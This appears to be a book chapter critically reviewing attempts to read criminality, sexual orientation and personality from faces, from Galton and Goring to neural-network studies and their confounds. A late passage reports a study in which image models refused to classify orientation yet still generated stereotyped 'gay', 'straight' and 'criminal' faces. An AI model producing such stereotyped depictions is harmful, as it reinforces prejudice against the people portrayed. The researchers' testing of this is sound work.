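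The first composites combined portraits of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. Galton reported in *Composite Portraits* that the composites were much better looking than the men themselves, because the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared. He concluded that they showed "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime". By 1883 he was blunter, writing in *Description of the Composites* that his convict composites were "interesting negatively rather than positively" and had "no villainy written on them". The individual faces still looked villainous to him, but in different ways that cancelled out when combined.

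Galton honestly reported a negative result, but his method could easily have missed a difference. He describes sorting portraits of 56 women with the same disease into 20 with thinner features and 36 with thicker ones. The two composites still looked much alike because so many of the faces were close to the middle. If blending could hide a difference he had selected for, it could hide a subtler one among convicts. His composites are evidence against a single criminal face, but they don't show whether criminals have more unusual faces than other people, an idea that returned in 2016.

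Galton also thought that what remained in the convict composites was common humanity "of a low type". The photographs could not support that claim without a composite, for comparison, of honest men from the same streets, photographed in the same way.

### Goring's convicts

Charles Goring, a medical officer in English prisons, made the comparison on a large scale. Lombroso-Ferrero says that Griffiths, a prison official sympathetic to her father, began the project, and that Goring, who opposed Lombroso's doctrines, took it over in 1903. Working with the statistician Karl Pearson's laboratory, Goring and other prison doctors collected data on 96 traits in more than 3,000 convicts. He published the results in 1913 as *The English Convict*.

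Goring objected to Lombroso's method more than to his findings, and wanted measurements instead of impressions. To show how far impressions could mislead, he compared a composite of 30 portraits of criminals that artists had drawn from imagination with a composite of 30 photographs of real criminals. The two looked very different.

He had little information about people outside prison, so he mostly compared convicts with one another. If criminals were a physical type, he reasoned, the signs should be stronger in men with more convictions or longer sentences, and should differ between, say, thieves and arsonists. Of the 37 physical traits he examined, only six had a correlation above 0.15 with the type of crime, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average across all 37 was 0.107, and chance alone would have given about 0.075. Height, weight, head size and the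 distance between the eyes had no connection with how often or how long a man had been in prison.

For a few traits, Goring also compared the convicts with other groups, including Oxford, Cambridge and Scottish students, schoolboys, London professors, German army recruits, Scottish asylum patients and the British Royal Engineers. After he corrected for age, stature and intelligence, very little difference remained. The convicts had slightly smaller heads than the Engineers. Goring concluded that criminals and law-abiding people "of the same age, stature, class and intelligence are identical", and that the born criminal did not exist.

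The convicts did differ from the general population. Except for those convicted of fraud, they were shorter and lighter, and Goring judged them much less intelligent. He explained their build partly by social class and partly by who gets caught, since a weak man has less chance of escaping the police. For example, if the police caught 40% of 500 small burglars and 20% of 500 big ones, they would have 200 small prisoners and 100 big ones. Someone who measured only the prisoners would conclude that two-thirds of burglars are small, when only half are.

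Driver lists the main criticisms that later investigators made:

- Goring seldom compared convicts with non-criminals, and the ones he used came from parts of society that produce few convicts. Other people had also measured them by different techniques.
- His corrections may have removed real differences. If criminals really were smaller than other people, comparing them only with men of the same height would hide it.
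- He did not test intelligence. The investigators put each convict into one of four grades, from intelligent to imbecile, by impression, although an intelligence scale was available.
- He assumed that everyone has some tendency to crime and measured it by convictions and time in prison, so he could explain only why people go to prison.

The criticism about intelligence is the most damaging, because the correlation of about 0.66 between crime and low intelligence was among Goring's strongest results. The prison doctors who graded the men's intelligence already knew they were convicts. Goring nevertheless relied on the finding when he recommended that the state regulate the reproduction of groups including the feeble-minded.

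Lombroso-Ferrero read the same book as a triumph for her father. Goring had admitted that convicts were "defective" in build and intellect, which she thought meant the same as abnormal. She also seized on his remark that finding a free man who resembled the convicts would mean choosing the smallest, least intelligent and most antisocial out of 13. But one in 13 is nearly 8% of free men, so such men were common and hardly a separate type.

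### Identity photographs and a neural network

In 2016 the engineers Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang posted a paper online, *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. They wrote that they had expected machine learning to refute physiognomy, but that it had done the opposite. Wu and Zhang (2016) later reissued the paper with a reply to their critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, at the front.

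Wu and Zhang collected photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. A program had gathered 1,126 of these from the web, and the men in them ranged from waiters and truck drivers to doctors and professors. The other 730 showed the "criminals". The researchers cropped every photograph to the face, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels. They trained four kinds of model and tested each on photographs not used to train it. The best, a neural network designed for images, put 89.5% of them in the right group. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

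Wu and Zhang said their method was free of human observers' biases, since a computer has "no emotions" and "no biases whatsoever due to past experience, race, religion". This is the old argument for mechanical objectivity. Nobody judged the faces by eye, but people had chosen the photographs, and other people had decided who was a criminal.

It is unclear what the label "criminal" meant. Police forces and China's ministry of public security had published 330 of the 730 photographs as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang described the men as convicted, although wanted suspects have usually not yet been tried. Their counts of 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders also add up to 771, not 730. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane,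 2024) describes the label as arrest. Some of the men from the web, who were labelled non-criminals, may also have committed crimes.

The best-known objection concerns facial expression. The model separated the groups partly by the mouth and eyes. In the paper's averages, the criminals' upper lips curved about 20% more, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were about 6% closer together. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington pointed out, in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, that a smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. People choose flattering pictures for a company website, unlike the pictures used for wanted men. Bergstrom and West concluded that the model was detecting which collection a photograph came from, largely by whether the man was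 smiling.

Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions. They said their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminal faces as somewhat more relaxed but not smiling, and suggested that the disagreement might be cultural. They also said that most of the web pictures were official portraits taken by organisations such as law firms and estate agents. These replies do not answer the objection, because relaxation is also an expression and law firms want their staff to look approachable.

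Other critics noticed that some of the men in the sample pictures wore white-collared shirts and others did not. Wu and Zhang answered that the models were given only the faces, so the shirts could not have influenced the results. But they apologised for not having been able to control for social class, a problem the shirts had brought to light, and expected that their models would do worse if they had. Goring, by contrast, had sorted his convicts by class before comparing their builds.

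Wu and Zhang had also tried to rule out false patterns in the original paper. They added random noise to the photographs to mask traces of particular cameras, and the best model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. Simpler models that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the mouth lost less. This is fair evidence that the cameras do not explain everything, but noise does not hide a smile, which moves the corners of the mouth. They also retrained the models on randomly assigned labels. Accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, which showed that the models had not merely memorised the photographs. But random labels also break any connection with smiles, class or the source of a picture, so the result would have been the same if the models had relied on one of these.

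The labels would be a problem even if every photograph had come from the same camera. Bergstrom and West mention research finding that juries are more likely to convict unattractive people. If judges in China have a similar bias, the labels contain the human bias that Wu and Zhang thought they had removed, and a model trained on them will learn which faces get convicted. Wu and Zhang later agreed that treating convictions as the truth had been "a serious oversight on our part". They also opposed any practical use of the method, calculating that a man it flagged had only about a 4% chance of being a criminal.

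The paper's other main result resembles Galton's. Wu and Zhang found that the average criminal and the average non-criminal looked almost the same, and proposed that criminals' faces vary more. Bergstrom and West saw a frown on the average criminal face and a smile on the average non-criminal one. The two collections of photographs differ so much that nobody can tell whether the greater variation comes from the criminals' faces or from the photographs.

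### Ninety-seven per cent

In 2020 Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported an even higher accuracy, 97%, in the *Journal of Big Data*. They used 5,000 police mugshots from a collection held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and 5,000 faces from five other collections made for research. Lombroso inspired their work.

Bowyer and colleagues listed the differences between the two sets. The mugshots were printed photographs digitised with a single model of camera, while the other pictures showed live people and came from various cameras. The mugshots were grey from the start, but Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour. The file formats also differed, and one of them discards fine detail to save space. Each of these differences matched the label exactly, so a network could have reached 97% accuracy without learning anything about faces. Hashemi and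 Hall had mentioned the different cameras and lighting, but thought these might have helped the network only slightly.

The label "criminal" was also wrong, because American police take a mugshot when they book someone after an arrest, and many people they arrest have committed no crime. Bowyer and colleagues searched a guide to the NIST collection for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them.

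They then showed how easily such a result can arise. They took 1,721 mugshots from the NIST collection and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, another research collection, and trained a simple program on 60% of them. It sorted the remaining 40% with 95.86% accuracy. But when they gave it 689 pictures from a third collection, FERET, which probably contains almost no convicts, it labelled 63% of them as criminals. A program can therefore score almost as high as Hashemi and Hall's network while being useless at recognising criminals, though this does not prove what that network had learned.

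Studies of human judges have had the same flaw. In one by Valla and colleagues, people seemed able to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, but the criminals' pictures were mugshots and the others were photographs of students taken on campus. A later Cornell University study took both sets of pictures from the same source, and people did only a little better than chance.

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that no such program could ever work. They ask which of five photographs of one person a researcher should label "criminal": one taken before he has thought of committing a crime, one while he is planning it, one after he has done it, one in prison, and one after his release. Labelling all five implies that he was born a criminal. Applying the label from the second photograph onward implies that forming a plan changed his face, and applying it from the fourth implies that the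 court's verdict did. The legal definition of a crime can also change without changing anyone's face. Marital rape, for example, became a crime in the various American states only between the 1970s and the 1990s.

This is a strong argument against the claim that criminality itself is visible. It is weaker against the claim that appearance is only correlated with conviction, because people with a lasting feature can be more likely to be convicted even if the feature doesn't cause crime. Most prisoners are men, for example, so a program that could recognise men would do better than chance at picking out prisoners from the whole population, without detecting anything about criminal character. The flaws in the data are enough reason to reject the published results, whether or not a better study is possible.

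Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a better study could use identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They also propose that journals reject any paper in which the examples for each label come entirely from different sources. This rule would have excluded both Wu and Zhang's paper and Hashemi and Hall's.

Hashemi and Hall did retract their paper, but the retraction notice says this was because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using people's biometric data. The notice does not mention the cameras or the labels, so a reader who knows only about the retraction could still believe that the 97% was sound. In another case, the paper's publisher, Springer Nature, retracted or removed nearly 40 publications that had trained neural networks on one collection of photographs, after deciding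 that the collection was unreliable, as reported in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*.

### Checking the labels and the comparison

Bergstrom and West found the flaw in Wu and Zhang's study without examining the algorithm, and a reader who knows no machine learning can usually do the same with similar studies.

Sometimes nobody can tell who assigned the labels in a study. Andrews and colleagues describe one that used pictures gathered from the web and sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5% accuracy. The researchers who ran it never said how they had decided which person belonged in which category, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with labels of unknown origin.

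Once we know who assigned the labels, we need to know their grounds for doing so. An arrest, a conviction and an entry on a wanted list are different events, and each depends on the police or the courts as well as on the person's behaviour. The firm that scores its applicants' faces for conscientiousness has the same problem if its labels reflect which faces its managers liked.

It also matters whether both groups were recorded in the same way. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes an experiment in which people guessed from photographs whether someone was rich. They were right about 57% of the time with dating-site photographs, but only 51.5% of the time with pictures taken under standard conditions. Most of what they picked up was in the photograph rather than the face. If the firm filmed its best-rated staff at head office and the others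 at a branch, its software might score an applicant on the lighting.

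## What is the machine responding to? Sexual orientation and personality from faces

The criminality studies took each group's photographs from different sources, so a program could sort them without learning anything about faces. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking all the pictures from one source, and avoid doubtful labels by letting people describe themselves. Their software may still respond to something other than the trait, because people who share a trait often have other things in common.

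Imagine a dating site on which 40% of gay men and 25% of straight men wear glasses in their photographs. A program sees one gay man and one straight man and has to pick out the gay one. If it always picks the man in glasses, and guesses when both or neither wear them, it will be right 57.5% of the time. For any yes-or-no clue like this,

chance of being right = 50% + half the gap between the two groups' percentages

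Glasses are a confound here because a program that detected only glasses would beat chance without learning anything about the shape of a face. A photograph contains many such clues, and a neural network can combine dozens of weak ones into a fairly good guess.

### Wang and Kosinski's dating photographs

In 2017 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University and Yilun Wang announced that software could distinguish gay people from straight people by their faces. They had taken 35,326 pictures of white users from public profiles on an American dating site and labelled each person by the sex of the partners they were looking for.

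Wang and Kosinski used an existing network that other researchers had trained to recognise people. It turns a face into about 4,000 numbers so that a computer can check whether two pictures show the same person. They fitted a simple statistical model that predicted orientation from those numbers, then tested it on held-out data, meaning pictures they had not used to build the model.

Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight person, the model picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% and 83% of the time. Human judges who saw the same pictures were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. The task was to choose between two people, one of whom was known to be gay, which is much easier than finding the gay people in a crowd.

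To see what set the faces apart, Wang and Kosinski blended the faces of the people the model rated most likely to be gay or straight, much as Galton had done with convicts. The gay men's composite had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the straight men's, and the lesbians' composite had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the straight women's. The researchers connected these differences with the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that male fetuses exposed to too little of the androgens, the male hormones, and female fetuses exposed to too much, are more likely to grow up gay. Androgens also shape the face, so the theory predicts slightly feminine faces in gay men and slightly masculine ones in lesbians.

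Their best evidence that the difference lay in the face itself came from a second model, which received only the positions of points around the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. With five pictures of each person, it was right 85% of the time for men and 70% for women. With the outline alone, it was right 75% of the time for men and 63% for women. They argued that a man can shave or take off his glasses but cannot easily change the outline of his face.

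An early draft claimed "strong support" for the hormone theory, in a passage quoted by the news site The Conversation. The journal's editors had the phrase softened, and the published article called the results consistent with the theory. In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang deny that the study was about the origins of sexual orientation. They describe it as a warning that companies and governments already own software that can expose gay people. But they also argue that the match with a well-established theory supports the validity of their classifier, and that support disappears if the differences between the composites have another cause.

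### Eyeshadow, beards and the height of the camera

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, both Google researchers, and Todorov, a Princeton psychologist, proposed such a cause in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the average straight woman in the composites seemed to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian did not, and that the average gay man wore glasses. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits through an online crowdsourcing service.

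The survey answers matched the composites. Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women, and gay men and women wore glasses more. Gay men were also more likely to say they liked how they looked in glasses, which suggests that fashion matters more than eyesight. Among men under 31, who are over-represented on dating sites, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men's fainter beards might come from low exposure to androgens. But in the survey, men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men of that age, which is hard to explain by hormones before birth.

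The straight men's composite also had darker skin, which Wang and Kosinski had suggested might be due to testosterone. In the survey, straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried the network's task using only survey answers. Guessing that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin when both or neither wore it, was right 63% of the time. By the formula above, that accuracy implies a gap of about 26 percentage points in eyeshadow use between the two groups. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70%, compared with the network's 71% from a photograph. The groups also had a real physical difference in height, with 10% of the lesbians in the survey and 5% of the straight women over five feet nine inches, but picking the taller woman as the lesbian was right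 only 51% of the time.

This shows that a result like the network's does not require a difference in bone structure, at least among women, but it does not prove that the network used eyeshadow. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the network did better.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that camera angle could explain the differences in facial outline. A photograph taken from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, and one taken from above does the opposite. They suggested that straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women to hold it high, while gay men and lesbians tend to hold it level. The composites fit this explanation, with nostrils more prominent on the straight man than on the gay man, and less prominent on the straight woman than on the lesbian. So a man can change the outline of his face in a photograph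 by moving the camera. They did not measure camera angles in the dating pictures, so this part of their argument rests on the composites and some selfies of their own.

Wang and Kosinski tried to answer the worry about dating sites by testing their model on some 900 Facebook pictures of gay men, and it worked there too. But people also choose their Facebook pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention an older study in which human judges classified gay men from online photographs with about 58% accuracy. When the researchers used Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted, accuracy fell to 52%.

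### Blurred faces and strips of background

Two researchers later repeated the work with new photographs and tried to find out which parts of them mattered. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, used 20,910 dating-site pictures, not limited to one race or country. He rebuilt both of Wang and Kosinski's models and added one of his own, which received each face shrunk to five by five pixels, leaving 25 blocks of colour with no visible jaw or nose. The table shows how often each method chose correctly from a pair, using one photograph of each person.

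| Basis of the guess | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski's network | 81% | 71% |
| Human judges, same photographs | 61% | 54% |
| Seven survey answers (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | not given | 70% |
| Leuner's network | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner's model of facial shape | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner's 25 blocks of colour | 63% | 72% |

In Leuner's data, the blocks of colour predicted sexual orientation as well as the shape of the face did. Women were easier to classify than men, the reverse of Wang and Kosinski's result, and the outline of the face, which had been very useful in their study, was the least useful feature for women. A fixed biological difference should produce more similar results in a sample of white users and a racially mixed one, though the two samples differ in enough ways that this is only a hint.

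Leuner also tested the rival explanation, and some of his results count against it. When he balanced the photographs so that equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, his network's accuracy for men fell only from 68% to 67%. Balancing glasses gave the same result, so neither is the main clue by itself. He found only weak correlations, at most 0.16, between sexual orientation and the angle of the head, and concluded that the two were not correlated. That conclusion is too strong, because he had already removed pictures in which the head was tilted up or down by ten degrees or more, and he looked at each angle separately, while a network can combine them.

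In another test he ran his models on six portraits of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who had photographed themselves in two styles, with and without glasses, makeup or heavier beards. The models gave both pictures of each person the same label. This is only slight evidence that presentation does not matter, because the test covered three people and the lighting and backgrounds were similar in each pair.

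In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) masked each picture from the middle outwards until only a thin border of background remained. The border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter photographs than straight men.

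Kosinski and Wang list both of these studies as successful replications. The studies do support their warning about privacy, and Dawei Wang draws a similar lesson, that blurring or masking a picture does not protect the person in it. They give much less support to the hormone theory, since hormones in the womb do not affect the brightness of a photo's background. Some difference in facial shape may remain once everything else is removed, but the 81% figure does not show how large it is. Kosinski made a similar point in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021). Responding to people who compared such research to physiognomy, he said that facial images contain many things that are not biological, including self-presentation, image quality and the direction of the head.

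*Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman 2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, contains an anonymous psychologist's complaint about the original data that remains unresolved. The complainants shuffled the order of the posted data and repeated the published steps for choosing photographs. They could not reproduce the reported number of gay men and lesbians in five million attempts, and after one shuffle the model's accuracy fell below 57%. They concluded that someone had arranged the data by hand. Gelman, who had not run the code himself, did not accept that this was the only possible explanation. A note in the posted file says that its makers added random noise and reordered the face data to protect people's identities. A shuffle that separated faces from their labels would also push accuracy towards 50%. The complaint is a reason to treat the 81% accuracy figure with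 caution, but Leuner and Dawei Wang also found some pattern in other photographs.

### Measuring without context

*Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) makes an earlier objection that would hold even if every figure were correct. It describes a "fallacy of objective measurement", in which researchers remove something social from its setting because the result looks more scientific. A laboratory can test for streptococcus without knowing anything about the patient's life. But "gaydar", the knack of recognising that someone is gay, began as a way for members of a small and often hidden group to find one another by signals they chose to send. Researchers who treat it as the detection of a property in the face are therefore studying something different.

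Gelman and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Tabak and Zayas, in which 24 students judged 400 photographs and were right 60% of the time. The experimenters had excluded pictures with glasses, jewellery or scars and believed that only the face was left, but a smile or a look in the eyes is also a signal. The people in Wang and Kosinski's photographs were signalling more deliberately, since they were on a dating site to tell potential partners whom they were looking for. A model that classifies their photographs correctly may be detecting a message they meant to send. Gelman and colleagues add that the brightness of some pictures, which Wang and Kosinski had linked to testosterone, could come from the filters people use to improve their profiles.

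Gelman and colleagues call the classification results interesting but object to what the researchers inferred from them about the general population and about biology. They also recommend that any such classifier have a third answer for uncertain cases, because sorting everyone into two groups hides the people in the middle.

Andrews and colleagues argue more broadly that no inference is free of theory. They say assumptions enter at every stage, because someone has to decide what to predict, which examples to collect, how to categorize them and what the result means. Wang and Kosinski's study, for example, assumed that people are either gay or straight and that self-chosen photographs are a fair record of faces. Many people still believe that a model trained on enough data simply finds what is there, free of the assumptions of the scientists who use it. Galton and Pearson hoped for much the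 same from statistics. The "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics also support the argument of Andrews and colleagues. They prove that no learning method does better than another when averaged over every possible pattern, so a method can succeed only if its built-in assumptions suit the problem.

Wang and Kosinski had a second network rate how female each face looked, and assumed without saying so that the rating measured facial femininity. If that network had learned partly from makeup and camera angles, the rating reflected those too. Andrews and colleagues call the reasoning circular, which seems too harsh, because gay men could in principle have scored as more masculine. But the score cannot distinguish feminine facial features from the effects of makeup or camera angle.

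Defenders of such studies can reply that a pattern strong enough to hold in new pictures must reflect something real, and Andrews and colleagues agree. Data always contain regularities, some from the world and some from how people collected and labelled the data, and each has many possible causes. Andrews's group thinks only controlled biological evidence could establish a particular mechanism for orientation. That is a high standard, since scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer largely without experiments on people, by ruling out rival explanations. But Wang and Kosinski had not ruled out the rival explanations for their results. Older twin studies also limit what the hormone theory can explain. In those studies, 52% of gay men's identical twin brothers were gay, compared with 22% of fraternal twin brothers. Both kinds of twin share a womb, so hormones there cannot be the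 full explanation.

In a 2024 study of political views, Kosinski and two colleagues controlled much more. They photographed people under standard conditions and told them to keep the chin at a right angle to the body. The correlation between predicted and actual politics was 0.22. Andrews and colleagues noticed that the features that mattered most, such as the slant of the brows, the nostrils and the edge of the jaw, change when a head tips forward. They suggested that liberals and conservatives had held their heads differently. Andrews and colleagues did not measure this, so it remains a rival hypothesis. They recommend that researchers use a bite bar, a neuroscience device that holds the jaw still.

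### The Photo Big 5

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, the economists Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) estimated the personalities of about 96,000 business-school graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. They scored the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and called the result the Photo Big 5. These scores predicted the rank of a graduate's school, pay, job changes and promotion about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. They were only weakly related to test scores, so they added information that an employer would not already have.

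These details come from a preliminary draft by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2024), which covered 70,593 men and 26,316 women who had earned MBAs from 110 American schools since 2000. The software was an updated version of a program by Kachur and colleagues, who had trained neural networks on photographs of volunteers who also filled in a personality questionnaire. In Kachur's validation sample, the correlation between the photo score and the person's own answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36. Squaring those figures shows that the photo score accounts for between 2% and 13% of the variation in the answers. Guenzel and colleagues point out that people's ratings of their colleagues agree with the colleagues' own ratings only a little better, at 0.30 to 0.41. By that standard, 0.36 is respectable as a finding about averages, but the score is still a poor guide to any one applicant.

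To measure the link with pay, they ranked graduates by how "desirable" their photo personality was and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The first row of the table gives the raw difference in first-job pay after the degree. The second adjusts for race, attractiveness, age, school, and features of the photograph such as blurring, glasses, smiling and signs of editing. The third also adjusts for the type of job.

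| Difference in estimated first-job pay, top fifth over bottom fifth | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| After controls for person, photograph and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| After also controlling for type of job | 2.8% | 4.2% |

For comparison, with the controls in the second row, the gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The sample is too large for chance to plausibly explain the personality gap.

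Guenzel and colleagues call a personality "desirable" if its mix of five photo scores went with higher pay in their sample. They took the weights from a regression, which estimates how much each trait goes with pay, rather than deciding in advance which traits employers ought to want. Extraversion went with higher pay but a lower chance of getting into a highly ranked school. Conscientiousness went with faster pay growth for men and slower growth for women. The same method would produce a scale from undesirable to desirable out of any five photo measurements related to background or taste in clothes.

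Guenzel and colleagues did not have anyone's salary either. The data company Revelio Labs estimated pay with a model that used the firm, position, industry, location and seniority. If two graduates become consultants at the same firm, in the same city and at the same level, and one negotiates $20,000 more, a model with only those inputs would assign them the same pay. The percentages in the table therefore reflect differences in the kinds of jobs people held, with one model estimating the pay for those jobs and another predicting that estimate. They reveal little about whether two people doing the same job are paid differently according to their faces. In the 2026 paper, Guenzel and colleagues emphasise sorting, reporting that people move into occupations where their traits are valued and earn more when the match is good.

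They offer three reasons to expect a link between face and personality. Genes affect both, and account for 30% to 60% of the variation in the Big Five traits. Hormones before and after birth may also affect both. Finally, people may treat someone according to their face, which can shape how that person behaves. For example, adults with babyish faces may become more agreeable because others expect it. They leave it to other researchers to determine which of these explains the link.

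Two further results count in their favour. The traits that predicted success were broadly those that earlier questionnaire studies had found, with conscientiousness and extraversion the most useful for predicting men's pay. Scores from LinkedIn pictures also closely matched scores from student directory pictures taken an average of eight years earlier. This match shows that the scores are reliable. Stable bone structure would produce it, but so would a habit of smiling with the mouth closed, or family money that paid for good photographers and haircuts both times.

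The controls include glasses and smiling, which were confounds in the dating study, but not camera angle or lighting. Controls on the photograph also can't rule out the possibility that recruiters prefer certain faces. If they do, those faces will predict better jobs even if they are unrelated to conscientiousness. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but recruiters might react to other things too.

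Guenzel and colleagues warn that using the scores in hiring would raise concerns about individual autonomy and about statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group. In the 2024 draft they also suggested that a photo score might be harder to manipulate than a questionnaire. That depends on whether the program responds to inherited features or to aspects of the photograph that an applicant can change.

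The facial width-to-height ratio has been studied for longer than the Photo Big 5. It is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper lip to the brow, so anyone can compute it with a ruler, without an opaque model. Guenzel and colleagues mention research from 2008 and 2012 that linked it to risk-taking. In 2017 Kosinski checked it in a sample of more than 137,000 people who had answered 55 psychological scales, and found no substantial link with any of them, including impulsiveness and the Big Five. The earlier studies had been small and mostly done in laboratories. Questionnaires don't measure behaviour directly, so his result does not exclude a link with actions such as fouls in ice hockey, but it leaves little reason to judge an applicant by this ratio.

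### Models that learn what people think

Some face-reading models are openly designed to predict how other people see someone. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, trained a model to guess a person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality scheme. The pictures came from large face-recognition datasets, and the labels came from the Personality Database, a website whose users vote on the types of well-known people. On 216 people it had not seen, the model's first guess matched the most popular vote 26% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

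Those voters usually know why the person is famous, and they have seen the same face in films and interviews. The model learns how the public sees a celebrity, and Chen and colleagues are careful to call its output "apparent personality". They propose that a robot could use it to decide how to open a conversation with a stranger. The robot would then treat the stranger according to what fans think of an actor who looks like him.

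General chatbots have picked up such impressions from the pictures and text they were trained on. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested two image models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini. When shown a face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both models consistently refused to answer, usually explaining that appearance cannot settle the question. They also refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

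Then the researchers asked the same models to alter a face so that the person looked gay or straight, without adding flags, symbols or other people. To avoid doing this to real people, they used 1,002 AI-generated faces. They requested eight versions of each face, one for each combination of the two orientations and four racial or ethnic groups. Google's model produced 8,011 of the 8,016 pictures. OpenAI's model refused about a quarter of the requests, more often for "gay" than for "straight", and sometimes refused a request it had accepted a moment earlier.

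Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time. A classifier trained to tell apart two random halves of the "gay" pictures did no better than chance, as it should. Hair contributed much more to the classifiers' decisions for faces that looked female than for faces that looked male, which fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair.

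In this experiment, both sets of pictures showed the same invented faces, which had no sexual orientation. A classifier still separated the sets about as well as Wang and Kosinski's network had separated real men in the dating study. High accuracy on pictures labelled "gay" and "straight" can therefore come entirely from shared ideas about what gay people look like. Real users of dating sites also know these ideas, and some dress to fit them.

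The stereotypes also appeared in text the models wrote. Datta and colleagues gave the altered pictures back to the models, without saying what had been changed, and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Across 28,472 sketches, people in the "gay" pictures more often worked in fashion or the theatre, and people in the "straight" ones more often played contact sports. The researchers then asked for faces of people with and without a criminal record. Both models complied more than 97% of the time, and classifiers could tell the two sets of faces apart with 71% to 87% accuracy, even though one of the two prompts forbade mugshots. Training a model to refuse questions about a person's traits based on their face does little good if it will still produce faces that show the same stereotypes.

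### Race in X-rays

A pattern can be real even if experts cannot see it. In 2022 a team led by the radiologist Judy Gichoya reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that neural networks could identify a patient's recorded race, usually self-reported, from a medical scan. In tests on data from several hospital systems, the networks could tell which of two chest X-rays came from a patient of a given race 91% to 99% of the time. Radiologists cannot do this, and they had not been taught any sign that would let them.

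The team tested the obvious confounds. Body mass index predicted recorded race only 55% of the time, and the pattern of diseases 61%. They also filtered the images until a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays, and the networks still predicted race. The labels were clear, and the networks stayed accurate on patients from other hospitals. The team treated race as a social category and did not claim to have found a biological essence of it. They warned that a diagnostic program might use race without anyone noticing.

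The pattern was real, and later work has traced at least part of it to how the X-rays were made rather than to the patients' anatomy. In 2024 William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* that the way technicians take and process chest X-rays influences what the networks predict about race, and that this partly reflects differences in how hospitals had imaged different groups of patients. Adjusting for these differences also reduced a known bias in which diagnostic programs missed disease more often in underserved patients.

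Another team reported in *Nature Medicine* the same year that diagnostic models do use demographic information as a shortcut when detecting disease. The researchers could correct this within the hospitals that supplied the data, but the correction often failed at new hospitals. The models that were fairest at new hospitals tended to be those that encoded the least demographic information.

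## What does the accuracy mean for one person? The polygraph and rare traits

Even when a pattern is real, as it was in the chest X-rays, a person flagged by a machine needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct. That depends on both the machine's stated accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait. If the trait is rare, a machine that is right about most people can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

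American agencies have long used the polygraph, or lie detector, to look for a few spies among thousands of employees. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee estimated how many loyal people such a search would accuse.

### How a polygraph test works

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, while they answer yes-or-no questions. Examiners treat these responses as indirect signs of lying because they believe that lying frightens or agitates people, which makes the responses stronger. They compare the responses to "relevant" questions, about the matter under investigation, with the responses to other questions, and suspect a lie if the relevant ones produce the stronger reaction.

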